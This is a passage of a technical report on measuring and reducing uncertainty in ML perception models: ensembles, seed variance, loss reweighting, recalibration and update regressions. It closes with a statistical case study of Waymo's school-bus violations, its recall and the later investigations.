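With 100 networks per ensemble, every ensemble outputs a probability near 0.5, so the ensembles barely disagree with each other. The uncertainty now looks aleatoric, even though it comes entirely from networks whose predictions conflict.

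Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network does something similar internally, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits at several widths and showed them pictures of clothing. The detection score in the table is the chance that the networks' predictions differ more for a clothing picture than for a digit.

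| Width | Detection score | Average disagreement on clothing minus that on digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.824 | 0.188 |
| 8× | 0.842 | 0.144 |
| 32× | 0.847 | 0.099 |
| 128× | 0.848 | 0.100 |

The gap between unfamiliar and familiar pictures almost halved, yet the ranking improved slightly. Because the measure had shrunk, a fixed alarm threshold carried over from the narrow networks would have missed many more of the clothing pictures.

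Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide one by selecting different subsets of its units, and they disagreed nearly as much as the members of a real ensemble. This is suggestive, but the procedure rewarded the subsets for being different, so some of the disagreement may be a product of the search. The extracted networks also detected clothing less well than the original network's entropy did. Kirsch accepts that the evidence doesn't prove the mechanism. The result of Dern and colleagues offers another explanation for the same behaviour, without any hidden ensemble, in which wide networks agree because they all approach the same infinitely wide network.

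### What a small ensemble can report

Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers from the EfficientNet family with 4, 8, 18 and 41 million parameters. They left three of the ten classes out of training and used them as unfamiliar inputs. The larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting inputs from the missing classes. Measured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both fell, but the epistemic share of the total also dropped, to about 20% for the largest networks.

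Part of that decline follows from arithmetic. Suppose all but one of an ensemble's $N$ members are certain there is no pedestrian, and the last gives a probability of $s$ that there is one. The total uncertainty is then $h(s/N)$ and the aleatoric part is $h(s)/N$, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction. Christensen and colleagues proved that, for two classes, no other arrangement gives a larger epistemic share at the same low total uncertainty, and they conjecture that this holds for more classes.

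With five members and $s=0.05$, the total is 0.056 and the aleatoric part is 0.040. The epistemic share is therefore 29%, the maximum for a five-member ensemble with that total. If $s$ falls to 0.001, the maximum drops to 17%. Greater confidence lowers the share in this way whether or not the model has learned what was missing. Using ten members while keeping the total at 0.056 raises the maximum from 29% to 42%.

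Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement on average, just as a small sample understates the spread of a population. Christensen and colleagues corrected for this by recalculating the result with each member left out in turn. After the correction, average disagreement hardly changed with ensemble size, except when the ensemble had fewer members than classes. Much of the apparent benefit of adding members therefore comes from estimating the same disagreement more accurately.

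### Better model or weaker gauge?

If measured uncertainty falls after a move to a larger model, the model may have improved, the uncertainty measure may have become less sensitive, or both. Both seem to have happened in the experiments with digits and EfficientNets. These studies mostly used small image classifiers rather than driving detectors, so the size of the effect in a detector is unknown.

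As language models grow, an ensemble's disagreement can fall and still become a better measure of epistemic error. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the true epistemic error into a part that the disagreement captures and a part that the ensemble's members share. In one family of models, the paper's fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the first part by 37% and the second by 48%, so the disagreement captures a growing share of the error. This doesn't contradict the EfficientNet result, because Christensen and colleagues calculate a share of the total measured uncertainty, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculate a share of the estimated true epistemic error. That estimate depends on how unpredictable text really is, which nobody knows exactly.

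The most direct check compares disagreement with errors on the same held-out people, before and after the change. The numbers below are invented, and a member that reports no box counts as scoring 0.

| Detector | Average disagreement | Wheelchair users missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.20 | 30% |
| New, real improvement | 0.10 | 15% |
| New, weaker gauge | 0.10 | 30% |
| New, probably both | 0.03 | 25% |

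The two columns need not fall in proportion, so the last case is a matter of judgement. A second check, deliberately withholding training data, can help. For example, the engineers can train the old and new detectors without any e-scooter riders and then test them on some. They can also train both on a quarter of the data. Disagreement should rise in each case. If it rises for the old detector but barely moves for the new one, it has become a weaker measure of model uncertainty. The engineers should also check whether wrong detections still rank as less certain than correct ones, and reset any alarm threshold, since Kirsch's results show that the scale can shrink while the ranking holds.

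For any of this to work, the two ensembles must have the same number of members, and those members must be equally independent of one another. Pretrained networks make the second condition easy to break, because members that share a frozen network differ only in the small part on top. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect of a shared history by training language models together and then separating them. Members that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent ones. When the members trained only small add-on modules after separating, disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four. A team that replaced five independent detectors with five heads on one DINOv3 network would probably see a large drop in measured uncertainty for this reason alone.

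Training settings can also change the reported uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* derives a formula for the variance between members of an idealised ensemble that fits its training data exactly. This variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the members' random starting parameters, so doubling that scale would quadruple the reported uncertainty without any change in the data.

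An ensemble of different architectures can reveal some of the errors that models of one class share. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* measured the spread of scores among YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. If one detector shrinks the image too much and another doesn't, their disagreement can expose the fault. But all five were trained on the same collection of photographs, so they may agree about anything missing from those photographs. Their scores may also follow different scales. In that case, some of the spread reflects calibration rather than model uncertainty, and engineers should calibrate each detector before comparing them.

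## Training procedure and the effect of retraining differently

Even with the data and architecture fixed, the result of training depends on many choices the team makes about the procedure and on chance, which nobody controls. Either can change the wheelchair user's score, so a team that retrains once and sees the score rise from 0.35 to 0.6 does not yet know why.

### What the procedure comprises

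| Element | What it is | Part of the gap it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The parameters before the first step, random or pretrained | Procedural variance; pretrained weights also change estimation bias |
| Data order | The sequence in which training visits the examples | Procedural variance |
| Loss function | The penalty that training minimises | Estimation bias |
| Regularisation | Limits on how closely the model fits its examples | Lowers variance, raises estimation bias |
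| Augmentation | Altered copies of training images, such as flipped or darkened ones | Lowers variance, can reduce errors under shift |
| Class weighting | Extra weight for examples of chosen classes | Shifts estimation bias between groups, can raise variance |
| Stopping point | The number of passes through the data | Stopping early leaves estimation bias and extra procedural variance |
| Final checkpoint | The saved version that engineers deploy | Procedural variance |

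None of these changes the approximation error. Jiménez and colleagues add that procedural variance would remain even with unlimited data.

Researchers disagree about which source of randomness in training matters most. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) cites studies that attribute the differences between runs to the starting weights and another that attributes them to the data order. It also cites Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit of the starting weights made runs disagree as much as changing the whole seed. Fixing the seed doesn't always make a run repeatable, because some detectors use calculations whose rounding varies from run to run.

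For small groups, the data order seems to matter a great deal. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict people's income and measured the gap in how each network treated women and men. Across 50 runs with different starting weights but the same data order, the gap hardly varied. Changing only the data order made it vary as much as changing both. The gap also jumped between consecutive passes through the data in a single run, because it depended mostly on the latest updates.

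Two checkpoints one pass apart can therefore have the same overall score but differ on a rare group. The effect may be weaker in detectors, since engineers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training. Still, comparing the last few checkpoints on wheelchair users takes very little effort and gives a first idea of how much their scores vary.

### Underspecification

A test set full of people walking can't show which rule for finding pedestrians a detector has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The random seed then partly determines which of these models the team gets.

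The study first appeared in November 2020. In one experiment, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

The medical cases followed the same design. Retrained versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs performed similarly on the four camera types in the training data but differed more on a fifth type absent from that data. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the first four types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. For a classifier of skin conditions, the gaps in accuracy between skin types depended on the seed.

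### Are some seeds really better?

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 random seeds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and found it surprisingly easy to get one that did much better or worse than average. This might suggest that a team should train many times and keep the best model.

Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on the same photographs. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half and found that the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that on unlimited photographs of the same kind, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.03 points.

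The runs differed in which photographs they got wrong, and those errors were almost independent. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs gets case $i$ wrong and the test has $n$ cases, independent errors alone give the measured error rate a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Suppose a test contains 200 wheelchair users. Every run finds 100 of them and has an even chance of finding each of the others. The variance is $100\times0.25/200^2$, so the miss rate averages 25% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With 20,000 people in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.25 points. A small test set can make equally good detectors look quite different. Including the same person in neighbouring frames widens the spread, because those errors are not independent.

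This explanation does not cover the pixelated photographs, because with 50,000 test images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, about a tenth of the observed 2.4. Jordan also found real differences under shift. Among 1,000 classifiers of everyday photographs, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.03 points on familiar images and 0.26 on sketches of the same kinds of object. In speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that six seeds differed by 0.04 points of word error on the familiar test set and by 8.57 on another collection of recordings.

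Jordan's result therefore changes how ordinary test scores should be read, but it does not refute the central claim about underspecification. Picking the best of ten seeds on the usual test set gains almost nothing, while picking it on recordings from new conditions might find a better detector, if a second set of such recordings confirms the choice. Runs also differ more in true performance when training stops too early. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, Jordan's networks had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points.

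### How much detectors vary

Overall scores on large collections of everyday photographs change little when a detector is retrained with a different seed. *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision for four detectors with three seeds each. Scores for single classes in driving data can vary far more. In *TREND* (2024), five runs of a lidar detector trained from random starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.10 points on vehicles, 0.23 on cyclists and 0.93 on pedestrians.

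In *EviScope*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-radar detector seven times on recordings from trucks. Mean average precision ranged from 25.0% to 26.5%. They also give the average precision for each class in three of the runs.

| Class | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 57.8% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| Pedestrian | 10.4% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Motorcycle | 46.6% | 48.3% | 43.7% |
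| Bus | 0.1% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Barrier | 2.9% | 4.5% | 15.1% |

The score on cars changed by 0.4 points and the score on barriers by 12.2. The mean covers twelve classes, so the change in barriers alone shifted it by a full point. The largest relative changes were in classes the detector barely recognised. The pedestrian score was stable here, unlike in the lidar experiment, so a team can't rely on a figure from someone else's detector.

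Results vary more between training runs when the training set is very small. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a pretrained model to new objects from a few examples. Over three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the score. On one dataset of lacrosse scenes, the scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2.

### Why a gain of one point may be noise

Suppose a team changes the loss function, retrains once, and sees average precision on pedestrians rise from 43 to 44. If the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma$ and each version has $k$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

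$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

For pedestrians, the lidar detector's score has a standard deviation of 0.93 points between runs, so with one run of each version, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the new loss had no effect, the team would still see a gain of at least one point about 22% of the time. A team that tried five useless changes, each against its own baseline run, would see at least one such gain 72% of the time. For vehicles, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.14 points, so a one-point gain would be convincing. With seven runs of each version, a one-point gain on pedestrians would be about twice its standard deviation, which is reasonable evidence.

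Lyu and colleagues encountered this when they tested a small module added to their detector. They trained the detector with and without the module, in pairs of runs that shared a seed. The first two pairs showed gains of 1.7 and 1.4 points on a score that combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes. After seven pairs, the average gain was 0.31 points, with a standard error of 0.36. They estimated that a good chance of confirming an effect that small would require about 80 pairs, which would take roughly 1,200 GPU-days.

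Their most promising result on a subset of objects also failed to replicate. On the first pair, the module raised recall by 5.0 points for distant objects with few radar returns, where they had expected it to help. They specified a test before looking at two more pairs, which showed losses of 0.7 and 0.6 points.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, make a similar calculation for medical imaging. They find that when the standard deviation between seeds is one point, one-point differences are very likely to be false, however large the test set is. This is probably too pessimistic for large test sets, because they took the variation from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, and by Jordan's argument much of such variation would disappear with a larger test set. They acknowledge that their estimate may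 be too high for large test sets. This objection is weaker for rare groups, whose test sets are usually small.

### Reweighting and other losses

Each of the 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes would have to count 414 times for them to have as much total weight as the adult pedestrians. This would strongly push the detector to learn what wheelchairs look like, but any wrong label among those boxes would also count 414 times. Once a large network has memorised the boxes, its loss on them is close to zero, so multiplying that loss changes little.

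Class weights also move scores directly. If a share $q$ of objects that look alike to the detector are people, and people carry weight $w$, the best score under the usual loss is

$$s=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

For $q=0.35$ and $w=2$, this is 0.52. Doubling the weight of pedestrians would thus raise the wheelchair user's score above the threshold of 0.5 even if the detector learned nothing, and would do the same for every bollard the detector cannot distinguish from the wheelchair user. Comparing miss rates at an equal number of false alarms shows whether the detector has improved.

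The measured gains from weighting can be large. In the test described earlier, giving more weight to images of partly hidden bicycles raised average precision on bicycles by five points. Lyu and colleagues repeated scenes with rare classes more often during training and reached 25.9% on average, against 23.1% in a single run without the repeats. The gap is six times the standard deviation across seeds, so seed variation is unlikely to explain it, but the single run also saw about 30% fewer samples and followed a different training schedule.

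A common alternative is focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the detector already handles well. For a real object with score $s$, the usual penalty $-\ln s$ becomes

$$-(1-s)^{\gamma}\ln s$$

where $\gamma$ is often 2. Under the usual loss, a pedestrian scored 0.35 costs 10 times as much as one scored 0.9. Under focal loss it costs about 420 times as much, so training concentrates on the difficult cases. These include hard objects and wrong labels, which no training can fix.

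Focal loss also changes what a score means. If background is treated in the same way and $\gamma$ is 2, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.35 when 16% of such objects are real, and at 0.65 when 84% are. A team that switches to focal loss and keeps its old threshold may therefore see changes unrelated to what the detector recognises. Other changes to the loss can help with a specific fault, as Meyer and Thakurdesai's did with unrealistically precise box estimates.

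### Augmentation and starting weights

Augmentation can improve accuracy as much as a large increase in training data. Jordan's networks averaged about 94% accuracy when trained with flipped, shifted and partly masked copies of the photographs. Without those copies, accuracy fell to 87.5%, about the same as after removing 80% of the training data. The variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with the reduced data.

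For the wheelchair user, useful alterations might include darkening daytime images or pasting the person into other streets. Pasting would weaken any link between wheelchairs and hospital corridors, but neither alteration adds a new type of wheelchair. The label must also remain true after the alteration, so the person must remain at least partly visible in a darkened copy.

Pretraining can improve a detector's average performance but make it worse on an important class. *TREND* describes a way to pretrain a lidar detector on unlabelled recordings by predicting the sensor's next readings. Over five runs, this raised average precision on vehicles from 69.0% to 73.1% and the mean over classes from 57.3% to 58.7%, but lowered average precision on pedestrians from 43.3% to 42.0%.

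### Averaging and distilling several models

Averaging the outputs of several trained models removes much of the procedural variance. In the studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, ensembles cut the standard deviation of scores between seeds from 0.024 to 0.005 on one lymph-node task and from 0.022 to 0.012 on pancreatic cancer (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Averaging can also raise accuracy. Jordan's networks trained without augmentation scored 87.5% individually and 91.2% as a large ensemble, though the RetinaNet ensemble described earlier gained less than a point.

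Distillation tries to keep the benefit without the running cost. Engineers train a single student network to reproduce the ensemble's average output $\bar p$, using the loss

$$-\bar p\ln s-(1-\bar p)\ln(1-s)$$

which is lowest at $s=\bar p$. Suppose five members give the wheelchair user 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The student learns to output their average, 0.35, just as it would if all five had said 0.35. The disagreement that pointed to missing knowledge is gone, and what remains looks like ordinary ambiguity. A team that distils should therefore keep the ensemble for choosing what to label, or train the student to output the disagreement as well.

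### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration adjusts the detector's scores without changing the detector itself. Temperature scaling can't raise the wheelchair user's score past the threshold, because dividing a negative logit by a positive constant leaves it negative, which keeps the score below 0.5. A constant of 2, for example, raises the score from 0.35 to 0.42.

A more flexible correction could raise low scores above the threshold. In the earlier calibration example, 120 of the 200 reports scored about 0.35 were real pedestrians, so a calibrated score would be 0.6. After the correction, all 200 reports pass the threshold, including the 80 false ones. Lowering the threshold to just below the old scores would have had the same effect. The correction gives the planning software a useful number to weigh against the harm of a miss, but it does not improve the detector's ability to recognize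 wheelchair users.

The corrected score may still be too low for wheelchair users. Suppose 35% of all reports scored 0.35 are people, so the score is right on average, but nearly all of the reports with a visible wheelchair are people. To score those reports higher, the detector would have to recognise the wheelchair, which would require different training or different data.

*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) trains a second model to estimate the probability that the first gives to the true class. If the first network scores a person 0.7 as a bollard and 0.2 as a pedestrian, its ordinary confidence is 0.7, but the second model's target is 0.2. This method detected mistakes better than strong existing measures, both in image classification and in labelling street scenes pixel by pixel. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change which predictions rank as doubtful,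 but the first network still classifies the person as a bollard.

All of these corrections depend on the labelled data used to fit them. The two retina classifiers had nearly the same calibration on four cameras, so a correction fitted on those images would have been nearly the same for both. That correction could not have been right for both on the fifth camera.

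## Checking that a repair worked

A team that has retrained its detector on more wheelchair users has to show that the detector finds wheelchair users it has never seen, that it still finds the people it used to find, and that the vehicle now behaves differently on the road. The team can check most of the first two using labelled recordings. The third is much harder to show. Waymo's attempt to fix how its cars behave around school buses, for example, was still under federal review a year after the company released the software.

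### Testing on fresh examples

Rerunning only the cases that the old detector missed tends to make a repair look more successful than it is. In the earlier example of 200 wheelchair users, every training run finds the same 100 and has an even chance of finding each of the others, so the old detector misses about 50. If the team retrains with a new seed and changes nothing else, the new detector will find about 25 of those 50, and the team may believe it has fixed half the problem. But the new detector also misses about 25 people whom the old one found, so the total number of misses is still about 50. The test set therefore has to include people regardless of whether the old detector missed them.

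A test set chosen in the same way as the new training data also makes the repair look more effective than it is. Suppose the old detector missed 30% of wheelchair users everywhere. The team adds recordings from lit crossings near hospitals, and the miss rate falls to 5% at such crossings and 28% elsewhere. If 80% of the test set comes from such crossings, the measured miss rate is 9.6%. If only 20% of real encounters happen at them, the miss rate on the road is 23.4%. NVIDIA's night-driving trial may have had this problem.

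A test set also becomes less reliable as the team reuses it to compare repairs. Even if ten repairs have no effect, chance differences between seeds will make the best one look almost four points better than average on those 200 people. The team should therefore measure the best repair once more on different people and streets.

### Update regressions

An update regression is a case that the old model handled correctly and the retrained one gets wrong. As with the seed test, engineers find these cases by comparing results person by person. The numbers below are invented.

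| 200 wheelchair users | New detector finds | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector found | 130 | 10 |
| Old detector missed | 40 | 20 |

The miss rate fell from 30% to 15%. Of the 50 people for whom the result changed, the new detector found 40 whom the old one had missed, and missed 10 whom the old one had found. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if the repair had made no difference, so the improvement is real for these two networks. But if nine of the ten newly missed people use powered chairs, the repair has also made the detector worse at finding powered-chair users.

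The larger the group, the more new misses a lower miss rate can hide. If a repair reduces the miss rate among 100,000 adult pedestrians from 10% to 9.5%, the model misses 500 fewer people. It could now detect 500 people it used to miss and still detect everyone it detected before, or it could detect 2,500 people it used to miss and miss 2,000 it used to detect.

Some regressions are caused only by the random seed. If 90% of training runs find a certain person, the chance that one run finds that person and the next does not is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. An ensemble of five networks that decides by majority vote finds the same person 99.1% of the time, which lowers the chance of a regression to below 1%. Voting helps less for a person whom only 70% of runs find, lowering the chance from 21% to 14%.

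Engineers can also train the new network to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, focal distillation, in 2021. It adds a term to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_i w_i\,D\big(f_{\text{old}}(x_i),f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two networks' outputs differ on example $x_i$, and the weight $w_i$ is larger if the old network got that example right. The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly training penalizes these differences. If it is too large, the new network will copy the old one's behavior, including the bad rule that the team wanted to remove. A simpler precaution is to keep the old examples in the training data, because a network that trains only on wheelchair users will gradually lose what it learned about everyone else.

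None of these methods replaces a check on every group that matters, but checking many groups can produce false alarms. If a team tests 50 groups at the usual 5% level and no group has actually got worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%, assuming the tests are independent. With small groups, the tests are more likely to miss a real decline. Among 40 people, a doubling of the miss rate from 10% to 20% means only four more misses, which could easily be chance, so finding no significant decline in such a group is only weak evidence that the repair did no harm there.

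Before release, the fleet can run the new detector silently beside the old one and send the disagreements to annotators. This takes little effort and finds regressions on real roads, but it can't reveal a person whom both detectors miss. It also doesn't show how the vehicle will drive when it uses the new detector. For NVIDIA's path predictors, results on recorded drives were a poor predictor of how the vehicle actually drove.

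### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose the repaired vehicle meets $n$ wheelchair users and brakes correctly for all of them. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

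A test of 3,000 encounters without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Czarnecki's example requirement of one error in a billion would take three billion such encounters to support. If failures occur during the test, the same number of encounters supports only a higher limit on the failure rate.

| Failures in 3,000 encounters | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
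| 1 | 1 in 630 |
| 2 | 1 in 480 |
| 5 | 1 in 290 |

Even a good system can easily have a failure during testing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without one. A team that restarts the count after each failure can eventually get a clean run by chance, so that run is misleading evidence of the system's reliability.

The bound assumes that encounters are independent, but a robotaxi may pass the same bus stop every morning. Thirty error-free passes there provide much less evidence than one at each of thirty stops. A standard correction divides the number of encounters, $n$, by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of encounters per stop and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 100 stops, 30 encounters at each and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 encounters count as about 440, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 150.

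The rule also applies only to the software that produced the record. The count restarts with each new release, unless the company can show that the change could not have affected the behaviour in question. This is hard to show for a learned model, because retraining can change any output.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its folding stop sign out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to children getting off. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an evaluation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA notes that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and judges it likely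 that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. The cars had long included features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could infer that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and make the car drive on. By Waymo's account, then, the fault was an update regression in the driving system as a whole rather than in a detector.

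This is a problem for arguments that infer safety from mileage. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the release existed. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, different software had driven the earlier miles, and their safety did not predict how the new software would behave around school buses.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. A company committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, though the cars already had the update. The report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed the changes had made its cars better than human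 drivers in such situations.

The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, disagreed. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyers complained on 20 November that five violations had occurred after Waymo reported the updates in a letter of 5 November. These violations do not necessarily show that the updates failed, because some or all of the cars may have been running the old software. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025) dates the most recent violation to 14 November, when the update was still going out.

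The later violations are harder to dismiss. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The district's transport director said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes bus video from 19 December in which a car slowed but didn't fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. More violations followed on 12 and 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March 2026.

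Four hours with seven buses could not have shown that the problem was solved, and Waymo described the session as data collection rather than a test. The number of passes matters less than the number of different buses. If the software handles each type of bus either well or badly, success on all seven rules out only a failure rate above 35% of types. (The exact formula gives 35%. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number.)

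On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked and what caused the school bus incidents that happened after the fix. Opening the query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

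### Did the rate fall?

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and almost a year between the end of the update and the recall query. With invented counts of 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in 38 school weeks after it, most incidents come after the fix, but the weekly rate falls by 70%. The real totals are confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation.

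Violation counts from Austin allow a rough check of whether Waymo's school bus repair worked. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cites 19 documented violations by late November, after roughly 13 weeks of school. By mid-January the school district had counted 24, which is five more in perhaps five and a half weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight. If the rate hadn't changed, five or fewer would still occur by chance about one time in five, so the figures are consistent with both Waymo's claim of "material improvement" and no improvement.

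Cars with the update still passed stopped buses, although Waymo said in its recall report that the update "addresses this issue". Either the fix was incomplete or another fault caused the same behaviour.

The claim of no citations since March could be much stronger evidence. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". At 2,000 a week, there would be 40,000 encounters over 20 school weeks. If every violation led to a citation, the 3/n rule would put the violation rate below 1 in 13,000.

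But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and someone to issue it. If only a share $d$ of violations leads to citations, the bound becomes $3/(nd)$, which is about 1 in 1,300 for $d=0.1$. "Encounters" may also include buses that weren't stopped, and excluding those would make $n$ smaller. Waymo doesn't need to rely on citations, because its cars record their own drives. Its own monitoring found the first event in its recall report, which never led to a citation. A count of violations from those recordings, together with the number of stopped buses the cars met, would be far more convincing.

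The comparison with human drivers has the same gap. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 are about 0.7% of the half-year figure, so its cars did better than the average vehicle only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic meeting stopped buses. Koopman roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, while Waymo says they were better.

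### Perception, planning or human error

A perception team most needs to know whether the cars failed to detect the signals or detected them and drove on anyway. Waymo's recall report suggests the fault was in prediction and planning, since a car that yields to a bus and then drives on to avoid blocking it must already have recognised the bus. If so, more labelled pictures of school buses would not have helped.

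Other evidence suggests that perception problems contributed to at least some incidents. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to its car in the Atlanta case. It described the December session in Austin as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that the cars had trouble reading the lights. The district's transport director said that some cars didn't stop at all before approaching a bus, whereas the recall describes cars that were stopping or had stopped.

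It's also doubtful that the August release caused every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city since May 2025. If the count starts in May because a case happened then, the release can't have caused that one. In at least one later incident, a person gave the car a wrong answer.

The public record doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of every incident, with the predicted movements of other road users, the car's planned path and, where needed, views of what its perception reported. This is the right material for separating the causes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, hasn't yet determined the probable cause either.

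### The wrong answer on 12 January

Even after a good repair, the vehicle will still be unsure in some encounters, and how it responds then matters as much as its detector. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case. On a clear, dry morning in Austin, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped facing it on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered.

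The car's first response, stopping, was correct. Stopping is a good fallback on a city street, where waiting does little harm, but it works less well on a motorway, where a stationary car is a hazard. Every stop also needs a rule for when to move again. In the autumn, the cars moved too early because of the rule about blocking other vehicles, and on 12 January the remote worker released the car too early.

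Asking a person is sensible only if the system allows for the person being wrong. Suppose the car's own models put the probability of active signals at 0.7, and remote workers give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After a "no", the probability is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.01}{0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.99}\approx0.023$$

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the probability that the bus is active is below 1/101, or about 1%. The probability here is still above that, so the car should keep waiting or ask someone else. If the car's own estimate had been 30%, a single "no" would have lowered the probability to 0.4%, and the car could have driven on. The NTSB hasn't reported the car's own estimate or why the worker answered no, so it is unclear whether such a rule would have helped. A Senate investigation has also questioned how self-driving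 companies use remote operators more generally, according to School Bus Fleet.

A second model, on board or in the cloud, could answer faster than a person. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If two models each miss 2% of active buses independently, both miss the same bus 0.04% of the time. If half of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as low sun behind the bus, both miss it about 1% of the time, 25 times as often. A second model trained on the same recordings is likely to be closer to the second case, as is a second remote worker watching the same poor video.

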